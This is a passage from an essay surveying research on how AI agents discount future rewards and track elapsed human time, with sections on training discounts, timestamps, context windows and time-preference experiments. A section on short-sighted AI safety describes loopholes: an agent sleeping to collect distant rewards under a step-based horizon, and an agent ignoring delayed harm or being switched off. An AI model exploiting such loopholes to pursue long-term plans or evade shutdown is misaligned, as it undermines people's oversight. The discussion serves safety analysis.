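| No discount (γ = 1) | Nothing | Free | Free |
| γ = 0.95 per turn | Turns | 5% of the reward | 95% of the reward |
| Penalty like Composer 2's | Tokens, tool calls and turns | The cost of one call | The cost of about 60 calls |
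| Cap on turns | Turns | 1 turn | 60 turns |
| Reward like MiniMax's | Seconds | One hour | One hour |
| Time limit | Seconds | One hour | One hour |

When a method discounts by turns, tokens or calls, a faster agent discounts a reward more heavily over the same wait only if it uses its speed to check more often. If the agent sleeps through the wait, its speed doesn't change the discount.

### Does the trained agent keep the discount?

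An agent trained with a steep discount may not care less about the future, because the discount factor is part of the training procedure, where it helps determine which behaviour is reinforced. Ma and colleagues' discounted agents learned to take fewer turns, which could be a preference for early rewards or a habit of working briefly. To find out, researchers would have to give such agents choices between earlier and later outcomes while holding the number of turns constant.

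*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar habit. When the researchers lowered the discount factor on the reward for correct answers, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. This resembles impatience, but a model that quickly abandons an approach to a math problem might still advise a customer to save for retirement.

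The same researchers used different discount factors for different rewards. They found that a low factor worked best for a penalty on repetition, because it linked the penalty to the words that had just caused it, while a high factor worked better for rewarding correct answers. This kind of training has no single discount factor that the model could have adopted.

The discount might depend on what the user asks for. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests training one model with several discount rates, each linked to an instruction, such as a steep discount for "Work as quickly as possible" and a shallow one for "Take as much time as needed."

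Training without a discount doesn't guarantee patience either. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and it could pick up their habit of discounting. Researchers can test for this by asking the finished model to choose between sooner and later outcomes.

### Would a short-sighted AI be safer?

Some people want to make an AI care only about near-term results, so that it has little reason to spend years accumulating power. One advocate added that such an AI would not try to make itself more patient, because a more patient version would achieve less of what the AI values now.

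That argument works for an AI with a steady discount rate, but not for one that discounts hyperbolically, as many people do. Today, such an AI would rather have 150 in thirteen months than 100 in twelve, but it can predict that in a year it will prefer the 100. It therefore has a reason to change itself now so that it will wait for the 150.

The proposal also depends on whether the horizon is set in steps or in clock time. Suppose designers give an agent that takes one step a minute an effective horizon of one day, or 1,440 steps, and engineers later make it 1,000 times faster. If the horizon is fixed in steps, it shrinks to 86 seconds, and the agent will disregard almost anything a person does in response to its actions, including switching it off that afternoon. If the horizon is fixed by the clock, it still lasts a day, but the agent can now take as many steps in that day as it used to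 take in almost three years. The limit would rule out schemes that need a long time in the outside world, such as building a factory, but it would do much less to prevent schemes that mostly need thinking.

A horizon measured in steps also has a loophole. If an hour asleep counts as one step, ten years asleep might too. An agent could start a slow plan, go to sleep and collect the reward on waking, with almost no discount. It could also make distant rewards more valuable by running more slowly. A horizon fixed by the clock closes this loophole, because sleeping doesn't bring a reward any closer.

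A short-sighted agent will ignore harm that comes late, whether it discounts by steps or by the clock. If value halves every day, a harm of one million that arrives in 30 days counts for less than 0.001 today, so the agent would cause it for an immediate reward of 1. Designers could not reliably make an agent short-sighted just by training it with a low γ, since it might learn only to work briefly. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that an agent trained this way would also do worse on hard tasks, which gives companies a reason not to do this.

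In the forum debate about trade with machines, the advocate of steep discounting wanted to exempt human welfare, so that a machine would discount it at the same rate as people do. Designers could attempt this, because training can apply different discount factors to different rewards. But an agent that cares how a patient will be doing in ten years has a long-term goal, and more money or influence would help it achieve that goal. The exemption would therefore restore some of the motive to accumulate power that the steep discount was supposed to remove.

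## Do language models notice how much human time passes?

Training can make an agent favour rewards that come after fewer steps or fewer seconds. But once at work, the agent can account for a person's delay only if it can tell how long the delay has been. A language model lacks even the inaccurate inner clock that people have, and a company can make it write fourteen times faster without changing anything the model reads.

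*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as active while it reads a message and writes a reply, and on standby, computing nothing, the rest of the time. The model is in the same state after ten weeks on standby as after ten seconds. If someone replies "Thanks, what should I do next?", the model reads the same words whether the reply was written at once or a month later, unless the program that runs the model adds the time.

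While it writes, a model could in principle work out the time from the length of its own text:

T = N·v

Here N is the number of tokens the model has written, v is the number of seconds each token takes, and T is the elapsed time. But v depends on the hardware and how busy it is, and the model's input normally includes neither. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The formula is even less useful for messages from people, who can spend an hour on one sentence or paste ten pages in a second.

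A model that estimated elapsed time by counting its tokens could be wrong because someone had sped it up. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol asks a patient's daughter about an appointment and continues with other work in Ultrafast mode. After ten minutes it has written 450,000 tokens. If it assumes its standard speed of 54 tokens a second, it will conclude that 2.3 hours have passed, and it might stop waiting for her reply and choose the appointment itself. If it had paused instead, it would have written no tokens and might assume that she had replied at once.

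### Can a model tell how long its own work takes?

Wang and colleagues gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. The prompt explained that the same model had written both at a constant speed. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 92 percent, and rose to at least 93 percent when the prompt included token counts. The researchers then added false timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. Even when the prompt also included token counts, two models trained to reason at length followed the timestamps in 94 and 99 percent of cases, compared with 13 and 16 percent for the two smallest models.

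This shows that models associate longer texts with longer times, but they could have learned that from reading, without sensing time passing. They could have learned to respond to hurry the same way. When users said they needed a quick answer, the models shortened their replies by 5 to 11 percent on average, depending on the set of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. For a 300-token answer at standard speed, a 10 percent cut saves the user about half a second.

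Garikaparthi asked models to predict how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models were closer on average, but their forecasts had no significant relationship to the actual times. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-looking one finished sooner, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. Estimates made after the tasks were no better, with GPT-4o estimating that it had spent 42 seconds on tasks that took it 8.

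Newer agents do better, at least when they can look at a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time on each of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They tested three durations per task, ranging from one minute to 60 hours across the tasks. The agents could check the time whenever they liked, and nothing stopped them from finishing early.

| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times longer |
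|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time it was asked to take. On one hard question with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It started counting from that point and answered after 15 minutes. Astra kept time much better, though sometimes by waiting. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it paused after it seemed to have finished.

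The agents also estimated how long 23 finished tasks had taken them. With the full record of its work, Sol was typically off by 7 percent. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record, Sol's error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's errors reached a factor of about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. The accurate estimates evidently depended on clock readings in the record.

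All three agents tended to overestimate how long tasks would take. Each one's median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median task took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. These results suggest that today's models underestimate their own speed, perhaps because they learned about durations from text about people. That doesn't fit the picture of a fast AI to which people seem almost motionless. The models do make some allowance for being machines. In a smaller test, Sol and the older Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would need three to four times as long as they would.

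### Acting on old information

An agent that ignores the time between messages may rely on facts that have since changed. A share price from an hour ago may be badly out of date, though the radius of the Earth won't be. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses 76 scenarios in which an agent has already looked something up and the user asks another question after a short, medium or long gap. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly agreed, and compared the choices of 18 models with the judges' answers.

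Guessing would score 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55 percent, which is unsurprising because nothing in the conversation showed how long the gap was. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. Most models then looked things up more often, whether or not people thought it was necessary. They also looked things up more in conversations with more turns, so they may have used the number of turns as a rough measure of age. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before acting, they quoted a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

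Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested much longer gaps. In one scenario, a woman books a health check for 6 May, and the agent's notes tell her to fast beforehand and rest early. On 5 June she returns to the conversation and asks how she should spend the evening. The agent can check the date with a clock tool, but it has no record of whether she had the check.

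The four models that showed their reasoning usually checked the clock, and they nearly always worked out that the appointment had passed. Yet in 116 of 346 replies, a model noted in its reasoning that the date had passed but still helped the user prepare for the appointment. A longer absence didn't make the mistake rarer. When the researchers supplied the clock reading, models treated the appointment as still to come in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

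DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 58 of 87 replies, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 84. The scenarios were artificial and all in Chinese, but the difference suggests that developers can fix the problem without giving a model anything like a sense of time.

### Do timestamps help?

Timestamps help, but many models read them correctly and then fail to use them. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on everyday rules about timing. In one scenario, a user is having a tooth removed under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant has said they may drink clear fluids only until two hours before. At 10:05 the user asks whether it is better to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, 35 minutes after the user should have stopped drinking.

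When the researchers asked directly how much time had passed, the models answered correctly in 92 percent of cases. But they caught only 30.5 percent of the cases in which a user was about to break a rule or had just broken one. Claude Opus 5 caught 85 percent, and every other model caught less than 50 percent. Claude Opus 5 also gave the most false alarms, though only in 7 percent of cases where the user was following the rule.

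Models caught 36 percent of violations when every message had a timestamp. They caught only 19 percent of the same violations when the system gave them the current time and the opening message said when the event had happened, although they could have worked out the elapsed time by simple subtraction. Stating the elapsed time outright raised the catch rate from 34 to 42 percent in a large set of short conversations, and from 33 to 63 percent in a smaller set of longer ones.

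Deadlines produce a similar pattern. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes, counting each message as the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. GPT-5.1-chat closed 4 percent of deals when it was told the limit only at the start, and 32 percent when every message showed the seconds remaining. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, it closed at least 98 percent, so it could negotiate and keep to a limit it could count.

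Sehgal and colleagues also tried a reminder, without numbers, at every turn that the deadline was approaching. This worked better than the countdown, so part of the model's difficulty was turning a number of seconds into a decision to settle. Telling models to track the time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat's rate from 2 to 36 percent, but GPT-5-mini's fell slightly.

The most reliable approach is to have an ordinary program compare the dates. When Su and colleagues told their agents outright that the appointment date had passed, the number of replies that treated the appointment as upcoming fell from 73 to 0 out of 123. This created a smaller problem, because about half of the replies implied that the user had attended, which nobody had told the agents.

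#### Training a model to use the time

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples helped a few reasoning models, and further training on some of the scenarios greatly improved the results of the small open models that received it.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, went further and fed the elapsed time straight into a model's internal calculations, without writing it in the text. Inside a language model, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, h, which represents what the model has processed so far. Their method changes it to:

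h' = h + α·(γ·h + β)

The values of γ and β depend on how many seconds have passed, and α controls how strongly they affect the model. The model learns all three during training, while its original weights stay fixed. The researchers tested this on choices such as whether to reuse stored data or fetch it again, given how long the data stays valid.

A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, chose correctly 93 percent of the time with this signal and 55 percent when the researchers set it to zero. When they supplied a time from a different example, accuracy fell to 33 percent, because the model usually made the choice that would have been right at that false time. The model therefore used the signal but had no way to detect that it was wrong.

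However, the same model scored 99 percent when the researchers trained it with the elapsed time written in the text. Without training it scored 37 percent, whether or not the text included the time, so the improvement came from the training. The hidden signal did slightly worse than a written timestamp, and its main advantage is that a user can't change it by typing a false time. Siavoshian and colleagues point out that ordinary code is more reliable than either for rules this simple.

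### How much human time fits in a context window?

A model can also lose track of a person when too much text has accumulated since they last wrote. The context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, has a fixed size in tokens, so a faster model can fill it in less human time. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens. The table shows how long a model writing without a break would take to fill a window of that size.

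| Tokens per second | Time to fill a million tokens | Windows filled in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 hours | 1.4 |
| 750 | 22 minutes | 22 |
| 17,000 | 1 minute | 490 |

The bottom row is hypothetical, because the small model that runs at 17,000 tokens a second has a much shorter context window. Speed hardly matters in ordinary conversation, because two people would have to talk for 63 hours to produce a million tokens, and a model that stops between messages generates no tokens while it waits.

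The danger is greatest for an agent that keeps working between messages. Suppose the patient's daughter tells an agent at nine o'clock not to book anything for her father on a Friday, then goes into a meeting while the agent spends the morning comparing clinics. At 750 tokens a second, its context window is full by 9:22, and if the system simply drops the oldest text, her instruction is among the first to be dropped. At ten she asks it to book the earliest free appointment, and it books one on a Friday. Given the same two messages an hour apart, an agent running at 50 tokens a second would still have had her instruction in its window, which would not have filled until about half past two.

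Real agents fill their windows less predictably. If waiting for other programs slowed the agent as much as it did in Er's test of Ultrafast mode, the window would last about an hour rather than 22 minutes. But the pages the agent reads also take up space, and a long document can use tens of thousands of tokens in a few seconds. Some systems save room by discarding old reasoning.

#### Summaries, notes and pinned instructions

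One way to keep a request from disappearing is to have the model write a summary when its context window is nearly full and continue from that. This works as long as the summary includes the request, but a faster agent has to summarize more often between human messages. Suppose each summary has a 2 percent chance of leaving out the rule about Fridays. An agent that writes one summary in a working day has a 98 percent chance of keeping the rule, while one that writes 21 has only a 65 percent chance.

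An agent can also save notes in a file outside its context window, much as a larger replay buffer lets a fast reinforcement learning agent keep older experiences. Repeated summarizing doesn't degrade these notes, but the agent has to look them up at the right moment. They may also go out of date, as the accurate note about fasting before the health check did on 7 May.

Pinned instructions are more dependable because the system puts them in front of the model every time it runs. The daughter's rule could stay there all day, using perhaps 20 tokens. But someone has to decide what to pin, and a model may overlook an instruction even when it is in the context window. In *Before You Continue*, no conversation had more than 21 messages, so the rules stayed well within the window. Models still caught only 13 percent of violations when eight exchanges of small talk came between a rule and the user's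 question, compared with 19 percent when there was no small talk. They also followed a timing rule less often when the user had stated it than when the assistant had.

Repeating a fixed fact to a model may help only a little. When Sehgal and colleagues reminded negotiating models of the original time limit at every turn, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 40 to 47 percent, whereas an updated countdown raised it to 68 percent. For an agent dealing with a person, this suggests keeping a fact in its context that is updated as time passes, such as "The patient has been waiting for 40 minutes."

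### Waiting without boredom

A language model on standby can't be bored, because it does nothing during the wait that could amount to boredom. An agent that keeps checking for a reply may still give up, but these experiments show no sign that the wait feels long to it.

Even so, models can predict how a wait feels to people. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 60 people and 14 models pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which event had felt longer to the character. In one pair, a woman spends the evening either doing chores or watching a ceiling fan. For pairs like this, people said the empty time felt longer in 70 percent of cases, and models did in 84 percent. A model could use this knowledge to apologize to a customer who had spent an hour with nothing to do, but only if it had information showing that an hour had passed.

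Misjudging how much time has passed is more serious when the mistake could cause harm. Suppose a father tells an assistant that he has just given his daughter a dose of paracetamol, and later writes that she still has a fever and asks how much to give her. Another dose may be fine after six hours but could be dangerous after twenty minutes. If the messages carry no timestamps, the assistant should ask when she had the last one. In *Before You Continue*, models asked about the timing in only 3.7 percent of cases like this, and Claude Opus 5, which asked most often, did so in 17 percent.

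## Do language models prefer sooner outcomes to later ones?

A model could predict exactly how long a patient's recovery will take and still give it little weight because it is a year away. Researchers test whether language models discount later outcomes with a method psychologists use on people. They offer the model a choice between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later, vary the amounts and the delay, and work out how much larger the later sum must be for the model to choose it.

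### From choices to a discount curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 now or between half and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. Their standard prompt describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. They turned the choices into a discount curve in four steps:

1. For one delay, say 12 months, they vary the later sum and record how often the model chooses it.
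2. They fit an S-shaped curve to these frequencies and find the sum at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. Suppose it is $1,250.
3. The model then gives money that is a year away a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8.
4. They repeat this for other delays and check which formula fits the weights best.

The researchers compared the standard exponential formula with the simplest hyperbolic one, in which the weight after a delay t is 1/(1 + k·t) and a higher k means steeper discounting. Both formulas can fit a weight of 0.8 after one year, but the exponential formula then predicts a weight of 0.33 after five years and the hyperbolic one predicts 0.44. The smallest payment in five years that the model would choose over $1,000 now is therefore about $3,050 under the exponential formula and $2,250 under the hyperbolic one, so the researchers can use choices at several delays to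 see which formula fits better.

The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fitted the hyperbolic formula closely and the exponential one poorly. Larger models generally fitted the hyperbolic formula better than smaller ones, although the researchers left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve. They concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but that doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month values a reward five years away at less than 2 percent of its full value, while someone who discounts exponentially at 5 percent a year values it at 78 percent.

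### An interest rate for each model

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) directly measured how steeply language models discount later rewards. They tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model to choose for a user who could receive $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched the model's choices. For example, a model with a 5 percent rate should choose any sum above about $105 in a year over $100 now.

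The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Version from | Overall rate | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
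| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about $110 in a year to give up $100 now, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed about $106. OpenAI's newer model was also more patient than its older one, but Google's was much less patient. Newer models do seem more consistent. Fish and colleagues score consistency by how closely a model's choices match those of someone who always applies the same discount rate, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.91 and GPT-5 0.98.

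GPT-5's discount rate is almost the same at every delay, which is close to exponential discounting and doesn't fit the earlier trend of more capable models looking more hyperbolic. GPT-4o's high rate for one month does look hyperbolic, but Fish and colleagues suggest that a fixed cost for any wait could explain it instead. A steady rate of 5.5 percent plus a fixed cost of 60 cents would produce rates of 12.6, 6.7, 6.1 and 5.6 percent at the four delays, close to what GPT-4o showed. The effect shrinks with longer delays because 60 cents is a large part of the roughly one-dollar reward for waiting a month but a tiny part of the reward for waiting five years, which is more than $30.

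In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its response gave three reasons: the user might need cash in an emergency, the payer might default, and $5 was too little to justify tracking a future payment. These reasons concern risk and inconvenience, not delay being bad in itself.

Fish and colleagues also told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply. The models then made the right choice at least 94 percent of the time on average, even though the researchers picked sums close to the point where the right choice changes. So a model could follow a rate it was given, whatever its default.

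### How easily do the answers change?

*EconEvals* gave the user one of 36 names, and the choice of name had no significant effect on the rates. Differences between models accounted for 98 percent of the variation. But a name is weak evidence of how someone feels about waiting, and prompts that are relevant to waiting can have much larger effects.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the preferences of 12 models by instructing them to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Each of eight questions offered a choice between two payments of around 20 cents, one a few weeks later than the other. The models gave the number of the first question at which they would choose the later payment. The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor, from 0.62 for the least patient answer to 0.95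 for the most patient.

Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, shifted by close to the maximum of 0.33 in the right direction. Both were trained to reason before answering. They also became more patient when asked to act as a finance minister and less patient when asked to imagine living through a disaster. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented, which is the wrong direction, and its answers to the same question varied widely. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, whatever the prompt.

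Fish and colleagues tested the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o and got a fairly consistent interest rate from it. The format may explain the difference, because they asked the model to reason about one choice at a time, while Mazyaki and colleagues asked only for a number that summed up eight choices. Mazyaki's test is also too coarse to detect ordinary interest rates. A discount factor of 0.95 over a few weeks is equivalent to an interest rate of more than 60 percent a year, so models that discounted at 5 and 11 percent could get the same score.

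These models are now several generations old, but the latest test suggests that newer ones are still easy to influence. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested seven models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They used the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists designed for people and which offers 27 choices between money today and more money later. The answers are used to estimate k in the hyperbolic formula, with the delay in days. Someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week has a very high k, while someone who waits 117 days for $55 rather than take $54 today has a very low one.

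When the models were asked in a new conversation to think that they were under pressure, k was 2.8 times as high as without that request. When they first answered the questions normally and then got the same request as a follow-up, k was 12.6 times as high. For a model with a starting k of 0.001, $100 due in 30 days would be worth $97 at first and $73 after the follow-up.

Ozer and Nti interpret this as a reaction to cues in the conversation. If someone asks the same questions again and mentions pressure, a model could easily infer that the person expects different answers. They never repeated the questions without mentioning pressure, so repetition alone may explain some of the change. Either way, a trait that varied this much between two ways of asking would predict little about the model's behavior elsewhere.

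#### Playing a part

A model's patience also depends on the character it is asked to play. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of up to 20 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received the number of minutes that had passed and replied that it was eating the marshmallow or waiting. It earned one point for eating and two for waiting until the end.

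The model waited to the end in 76 percent of 19,200 runs. In half of the others, it ate at the first step. Most runs assigned it an age, a craving or both, and without either it nearly always waited. At any given step, the odds that it would eat were 66 times as high when it played a child as when it played an adult. Its behavior evidently reflects training data in which children find this test hard.

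Emotions can be part of a role too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in models either by asking the model to simulate a feeling or by adding a pattern of numbers associated with that feeling to its internal calculations. They concentrated on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and let it reason before answering.

Asking a model to feel an emotion often had extreme effects. For example, a model asked to feel mild fear refused every gamble. The researchers illustrate how this happens with a model that calculates that it should gamble but declines because the user wants it to show fear. Changing the model's internal numbers had smaller and less reliable effects, but the pattern of those effects was more like the pattern in people.

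Tak and colleagues estimated the chance of choosing a later payment from the length of the delay and the percentage by which the later payment was larger. Without any induced emotion, Qwen3-4B accepted a smaller premium for a longer wait, which is the opposite of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for longer waits, as people do, though it discounted only weakly over short delays. Sadness makes people less patient, but inducing it had no consistent effect on the models. An emotional shift in Qwen3-4B would be hard to interpret anyway, because its answers without induced emotion already made so little sense.

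### Looking for the preference inside the network

A model's answers can change with the wording of the question, so researchers have also looked for a preference in the calculations that produce those answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first.

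They first trained a simple classifier to tell, from the numbers that each layer of the model passes on, whether a text favoured the short or the long term. It was most accurate at layer 26, at 99 percent. But a network can contain information that doesn't influence what it does, so the researchers also used a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's output from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods of this kind pointed to layers 17 to 35, and especially to a component in layer 24 that moves information between different parts of the text.

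They also found that the model represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. In the few tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, this ordering becomes a preference for either the sooner or the later option.

Finally, they tried to change the preference by adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's output. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. If the two had been equally likely, the chance of the long-term answer would have risen from 50 to 77 percent. When they made the change slightly stronger, the model's writing got worse. The method worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier was most accurate.

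This is good evidence that something inside the model affects its choices about time. It may not be specific to time, though, because the same layers also revealed how reliable a chain of reasoning was. The evidence also doesn't show whether the preference is the model's own, because a model imitating or advising a patient person would also have to represent time horizons.

The model's behaviour was less orderly than its internal representations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When they set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on which option was presented first. Without a deadline, swapping the order did not change its preference. Of 30 models tested, only leading ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the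 Claude models chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

### Whose preference is it?

A model that chooses between $100 now and $105 next year could be expressing its own preference, imitating how people answer such questions, or giving advice meant to suit the user.

The results from *EconEvals* look most like advice. The prompt mentions a user, and 14 of the 16 models had overall rates between 3.8 and 7.5 percent, roughly what a cautious saver might hope to earn. If a bank pays 5 percent, a perfectly patient adviser should recommend $100 now over $103 in a year, because the user could invest the $100 and have $105 by then. That adviser would be accounting for the opportunity cost of waiting, without any pure time preference. GPT-5's rate was about 5 percent at every delay, which is what such an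 adviser would produce.

Imitation of people explains how models behave when playing a role better than it explains how they behave without one. GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically in one test, as people do, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose to eat the marshmallow sooner when it played a child. But models that aren't playing a role don't closely copy the people in psychology experiments. On the Kirby questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found values of k, the discount rate, below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for ordinary people, so if these models were imitating anyone, it was someone unusually patient. A person with a k of 0.013 would value $100 due in 30 days at $72, and a model with a k of 0.005 would value it at $87.

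There is less evidence that models have a time preference of their own, and some researchers doubt that they can have one. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that a prompt's framing of a task could readily shift how models divided money. They write that models don't actually want anything, but that training gives them tendencies similar to preferences. Such a tendency could still affect people, for example if an agent usually books a patient's earliest available appointment without asking whether a later one would be better. But to count as the model's own preference, the tendency should persist when the model's role or the wording of the question changes, and Ozer and Nti's results suggest that it often doesn't.

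It is also unclear what a payment means to a model that has no bank account and nothing to buy. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a test in which models could collect coins by entering virtual rooms that contained letters to read. In the most extreme cases, models went in and out of the rooms to collect coins and didn't read any of the letters. They may have treated the coins as a score to maximize. A model could treat dollars in a questionnaire the same way and choose a larger, later payment only because the number is higher, which would look like patience.

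A model's choices about money are a poor guide to how it would weigh slow human concerns, because money can earn interest. A patient can't invest a month of good health and get more back next year. An adviser could reasonably discount a payment by 5 percent a year and not discount the patient's recovery at all. To test whether a model discounts health, researchers could ask it to choose between a treatment that gives ten healthy days this month and one that gives twelve next year. They would have to make both outcomes equally certain and rule out any other benefit of acting early.

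### Would a faster model answer differently?

All these tests give delays in human units such as days and months, and none varies how fast the model runs. Moving a model to a faster chip probably wouldn't change its answers, because it would still read the same question. The marshmallow test takes the model through the wait step by step, but it involves no real waiting. Its 20 "minutes" last only as long as the model takes to write its replies, so a faster model would finish sooner without detecting the difference.

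A model might answer differently if someone told it how fast it was. As of December 2026, however, there appears to be no published experiment that tells a model it runs faster than people, or changes its speed, and then measures its time preference. A few studies come close:

- *Timely Machine* varied how long each action took in text-based adventure games and set time limits in multiples of a model's own average time per step. It measured how well models adapted their strategy, and did not ask them to choose between sooner and later rewards.
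- Wang and colleagues asked models which of two replies had taken longer to write, but not which of two rewards they preferred.
- *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) varied how much reasoning models did before answering, as a substitute for giving people more time to think. The questions were about whether someone had broken a rule.

The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could tell a model that it thinks 170 times as fast as a person, so a calendar month feels like about 14 years to it, and then offer it $100 now or more in a month. A model that discounts at 5 percent per calendar year should accept anything above $100.42. If it applied the same rate to its subjective years, it would require about $203. Even a crude test could detect a mistake that large.

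The result would be hard to interpret, because telling a model about its speed might prompt it to play an impatient machine, much as mentioning pressure may have prompted the models in Ozer and Nti's study to give impatient answers. To check, researchers could give some models the same information about speed and add that the money is for a human user, who will wait one month however fast the model thinks. If a model's answer were still $203, it would be judging the user's wait by its own speed.

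## Does an hour count for more in a faster mind?

An AI that judged a user's month by its own speed would misjudge the user's time. But even if it avoided that mistake, had no pure time preference and cared about everyone equally, it could still conclude that an hour matters more in its own life than in a person's, because it experiences more in that hour.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an upload, a mind copied from a human brain into a computer, much like one of Hanson's ems. They suppose it has experiences and runs 1,000 times faster than the original brain. The upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug falls. One second for a person is 17 minutes for the upload. If a court sentences the upload to four years in prison, it has to decide whether to count calendar years, which would last 4,000 years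 for the upload, or the upload's own years, which would be over in 35 hours.

They propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time for such cases, under which, when the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They don't argue for the principle, but they explain what they mean by subjective duration. A person on cocaine may feel that more time has passed than really has, but their basic brain processes probably run at about the usual speed, whereas in the upload everything runs faster.

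### A smaller share or a smaller weight?

Suppose the principle is true, and the upload and a person have equally bad headaches for one hour of wall-clock time. The upload suffers 1,000 hours of pain to the person's one. The person's headache is as bad as it would be if the upload didn't exist, but it makes up only about 0.1 percent of their combined pain.

This is different from caring less about the person. An observer could measure how much a headache matters as:

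w·b·h

Here h is the number of subjective hours the suffering lasts, b is how bad each of those hours is, and w is the weight the observer gives to the sufferer. An impartial observer uses the same w for everyone. Speed increases the upload's h, which reduces the person's share of the total, but only prejudice or favouritism would reduce the person's w.

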